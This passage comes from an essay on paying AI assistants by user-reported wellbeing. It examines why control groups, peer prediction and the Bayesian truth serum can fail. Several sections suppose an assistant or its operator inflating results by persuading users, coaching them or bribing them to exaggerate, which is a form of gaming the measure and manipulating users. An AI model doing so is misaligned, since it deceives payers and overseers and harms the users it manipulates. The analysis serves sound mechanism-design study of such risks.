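The bond totaled $5.32 million, according to Village Enterprise's *First Development Impact Bond in Poverty Alleviation* (2022). All but about $1 million was for outcome payments, and the rest presumably paid for the evaluation and running the bond.

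### Why doesn't a control group catch false answers?

In the first example of a wellbeing contract, users' average life satisfaction rose by one point. The assistant caused 0.2 of that, 0.5 would have happened anyway, and 0.3 was false. A control group would show a rise of 0.5 points, because its members also had the improvement that would have happened anyway:

users' rise − control group's rise = (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.3) − 0.5 = 0.5

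The monthly bonus would fall from $50,000 to $25,000, but $15,000 of that $25,000 would still pay for falsification. The false share would rise from 30% to 60%, because the control group removes only the payment for improvement that would have happened anyway.

Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but they may answer questions differently afterwards because only one of them has spent a year with the provider. In the Village Enterprise trial, for example, a household grateful to its business mentor might have exaggerated how well it was eating, while one that hoped for more help might have understated it. The measured difference between villages would include either effect.

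Control groups also have to be large. If individual changes in life satisfaction typically vary by about 2 points, a comparison of 100 users with 100 non-users would typically be off by about 0.28 points by chance, which is more than the real effect in this example. With 10,000 people in each group, the typical error falls to about 0.03 points. ACCESS's control group has the same weakness when used to judge individual companies.

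### Can payments make people answer honestly?

In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) proposed peer prediction, which pays respondents according to how well their answers predict another respondent's.

Suppose two patients have visited the same clinic. If one had a good visit, there is an 80% chance that the other did too. If one had a bad visit, the chance is only 40%. The payer treats a report of a good visit as a forecast (f) of 0.8 and a report of a bad visit as a forecast of 0.4, then pays:

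payment = $10 × (1 − (x − f)²)

Here x is 1 if the other patient reports a good visit and 0 otherwise. If the other patient is honest, someone who had a bad visit earns $7.60 on average by admitting it and $6.00 by claiming the visit was good. The honest report earns $1.60 more, even though the payer never learns what happened at the clinic.

Patients can exploit this method by colluding. If both always report a good visit, each earns $9.60, which is more than an honest patient can expect after either kind of visit. Later versions ask about several clinics and pay only when two patients agree more about the same clinic than about different ones. Patients who always say "good" then earn nothing, but those who coordinate their answers for each clinic can still get paid.

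*Trick or Treat* (Gao et al., 2014) gives experimental evidence that people do collude. It tested peer prediction payments, which depend on other players' answers, in a repeated online game. Players often coordinated on answers that revealed nothing about what they had seen. When payment didn't depend on other players' answers, most told the truth, so in this setting the incentive meant to encourage honesty reduced it.

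Peer prediction also works best when two people have experienced the same thing, and one user's loneliness says little about another's. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from his 2004 paper *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*, is meant for private questions. Each person answers and also predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

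score = ln(actual share / predicted share)

Accurate predictions earn a separate reward. Suppose people predict that 20% of users will say they are lonely, and 30% do. Answering "lonely" scores ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41, and answering "not lonely" scores ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.13. The method relies on people treating their own experience as evidence about others. If they do, a lonely person will expect loneliness to be more common than most people predict, and will therefore expect "lonely" to score well.

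The Bayesian truth serum has worked in some surveys. Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, and included some that didn't exist. People paid according to their truth serum scores claimed to recognise fewer of the fake ones, even when the researchers also offered them money to exaggerate. In a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists by John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), 1.7% of those with a truth serum incentive admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, though nobody could check it.

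An assistant that can persuade its users could make the truth serum penalize honest answers. Suppose people still predict that 20% will say they are lonely, but the assistant talks most of the lonely users out of saying so, and only 10% do. The lonely users who still answer truthfully score ln(0.1/0.2) = −0.69, while those talked into answering "not lonely" score 0.12.

A simpler problem is that the operator could bribe users to exaggerate. In the clinic example, honesty is worth $1.60 to a patient. Under the assistant's contract, a user who overstates their life satisfaction by 5 points earns the operator $25 a month, so the operator could easily offer the user more than $1.60.

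### When the provider talks to everyone who answers

The most successful of these designs took the report out of the hands of whoever gained from it. Gujarat's factories could no longer choose or pay their auditors, and China's cities could no longer edit their readings. Each design still left the party under scrutiny with some way to influence the result:

| Design | What protected the report | What could still distort it |
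|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's auditors | Random assignment, central payment and back-checks | Running a factory more cleanly on the day of a scheduled audit |
| China's air monitors | Readings sent straight to the central government | Blocking the machine, or cleaning only the air around it |
| Salud Mesoamérica | Outside survey teams | Clinics' own medical records |
| Impact bonds | A separate evaluator and a control group | Coaching people before the evaluator arrived |
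| Peer prediction and the truth serum | Payments designed to favour honest answers | Collusion, bribes and persuasion |

A wellbeing contract would be most exposed to coaching and persuasion, the least tested forms of manipulation. None of these field trials tested a design against a provider trying to persuade thousands of respondents individually. The collusion experiments come closest in one respect, but the players had to coordinate on their own, without an assistant that knew them all and could suggest what to say.

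Village Enterprise's position was the closest to an AI assistant's. It supported 14,130 entrepreneurs, and the payments depended partly on what people like them told surveyors. There is no sign that its mentors coached anyone, and coaching on that scale would have required many mentors to cooperate and keep quiet. An AI agent could hold all those conversations itself, at very little cost.

One feature of the Educate Girls impact bond would make persuasion harder: its results depended on whether children could read and do sums, and flattery doesn't improve those skills. Drilling children on the test might raise their scores, but it takes more work than flattery and teaches them something. For wellbeing, the nearest equivalent is to measure what people can do, such as how far they can walk, though loneliness has no such test.

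The other feature is that IDinsight surveyed the households between six months and two and a half years after the programme had ended, when any coaching would have had time to wear off. If people use an assistant every day, there may never be such a gap. The payer could interview people who have stopped using the assistant, but they may differ from those who still use it. Asking users to go without it for months could harm the people it really helps.
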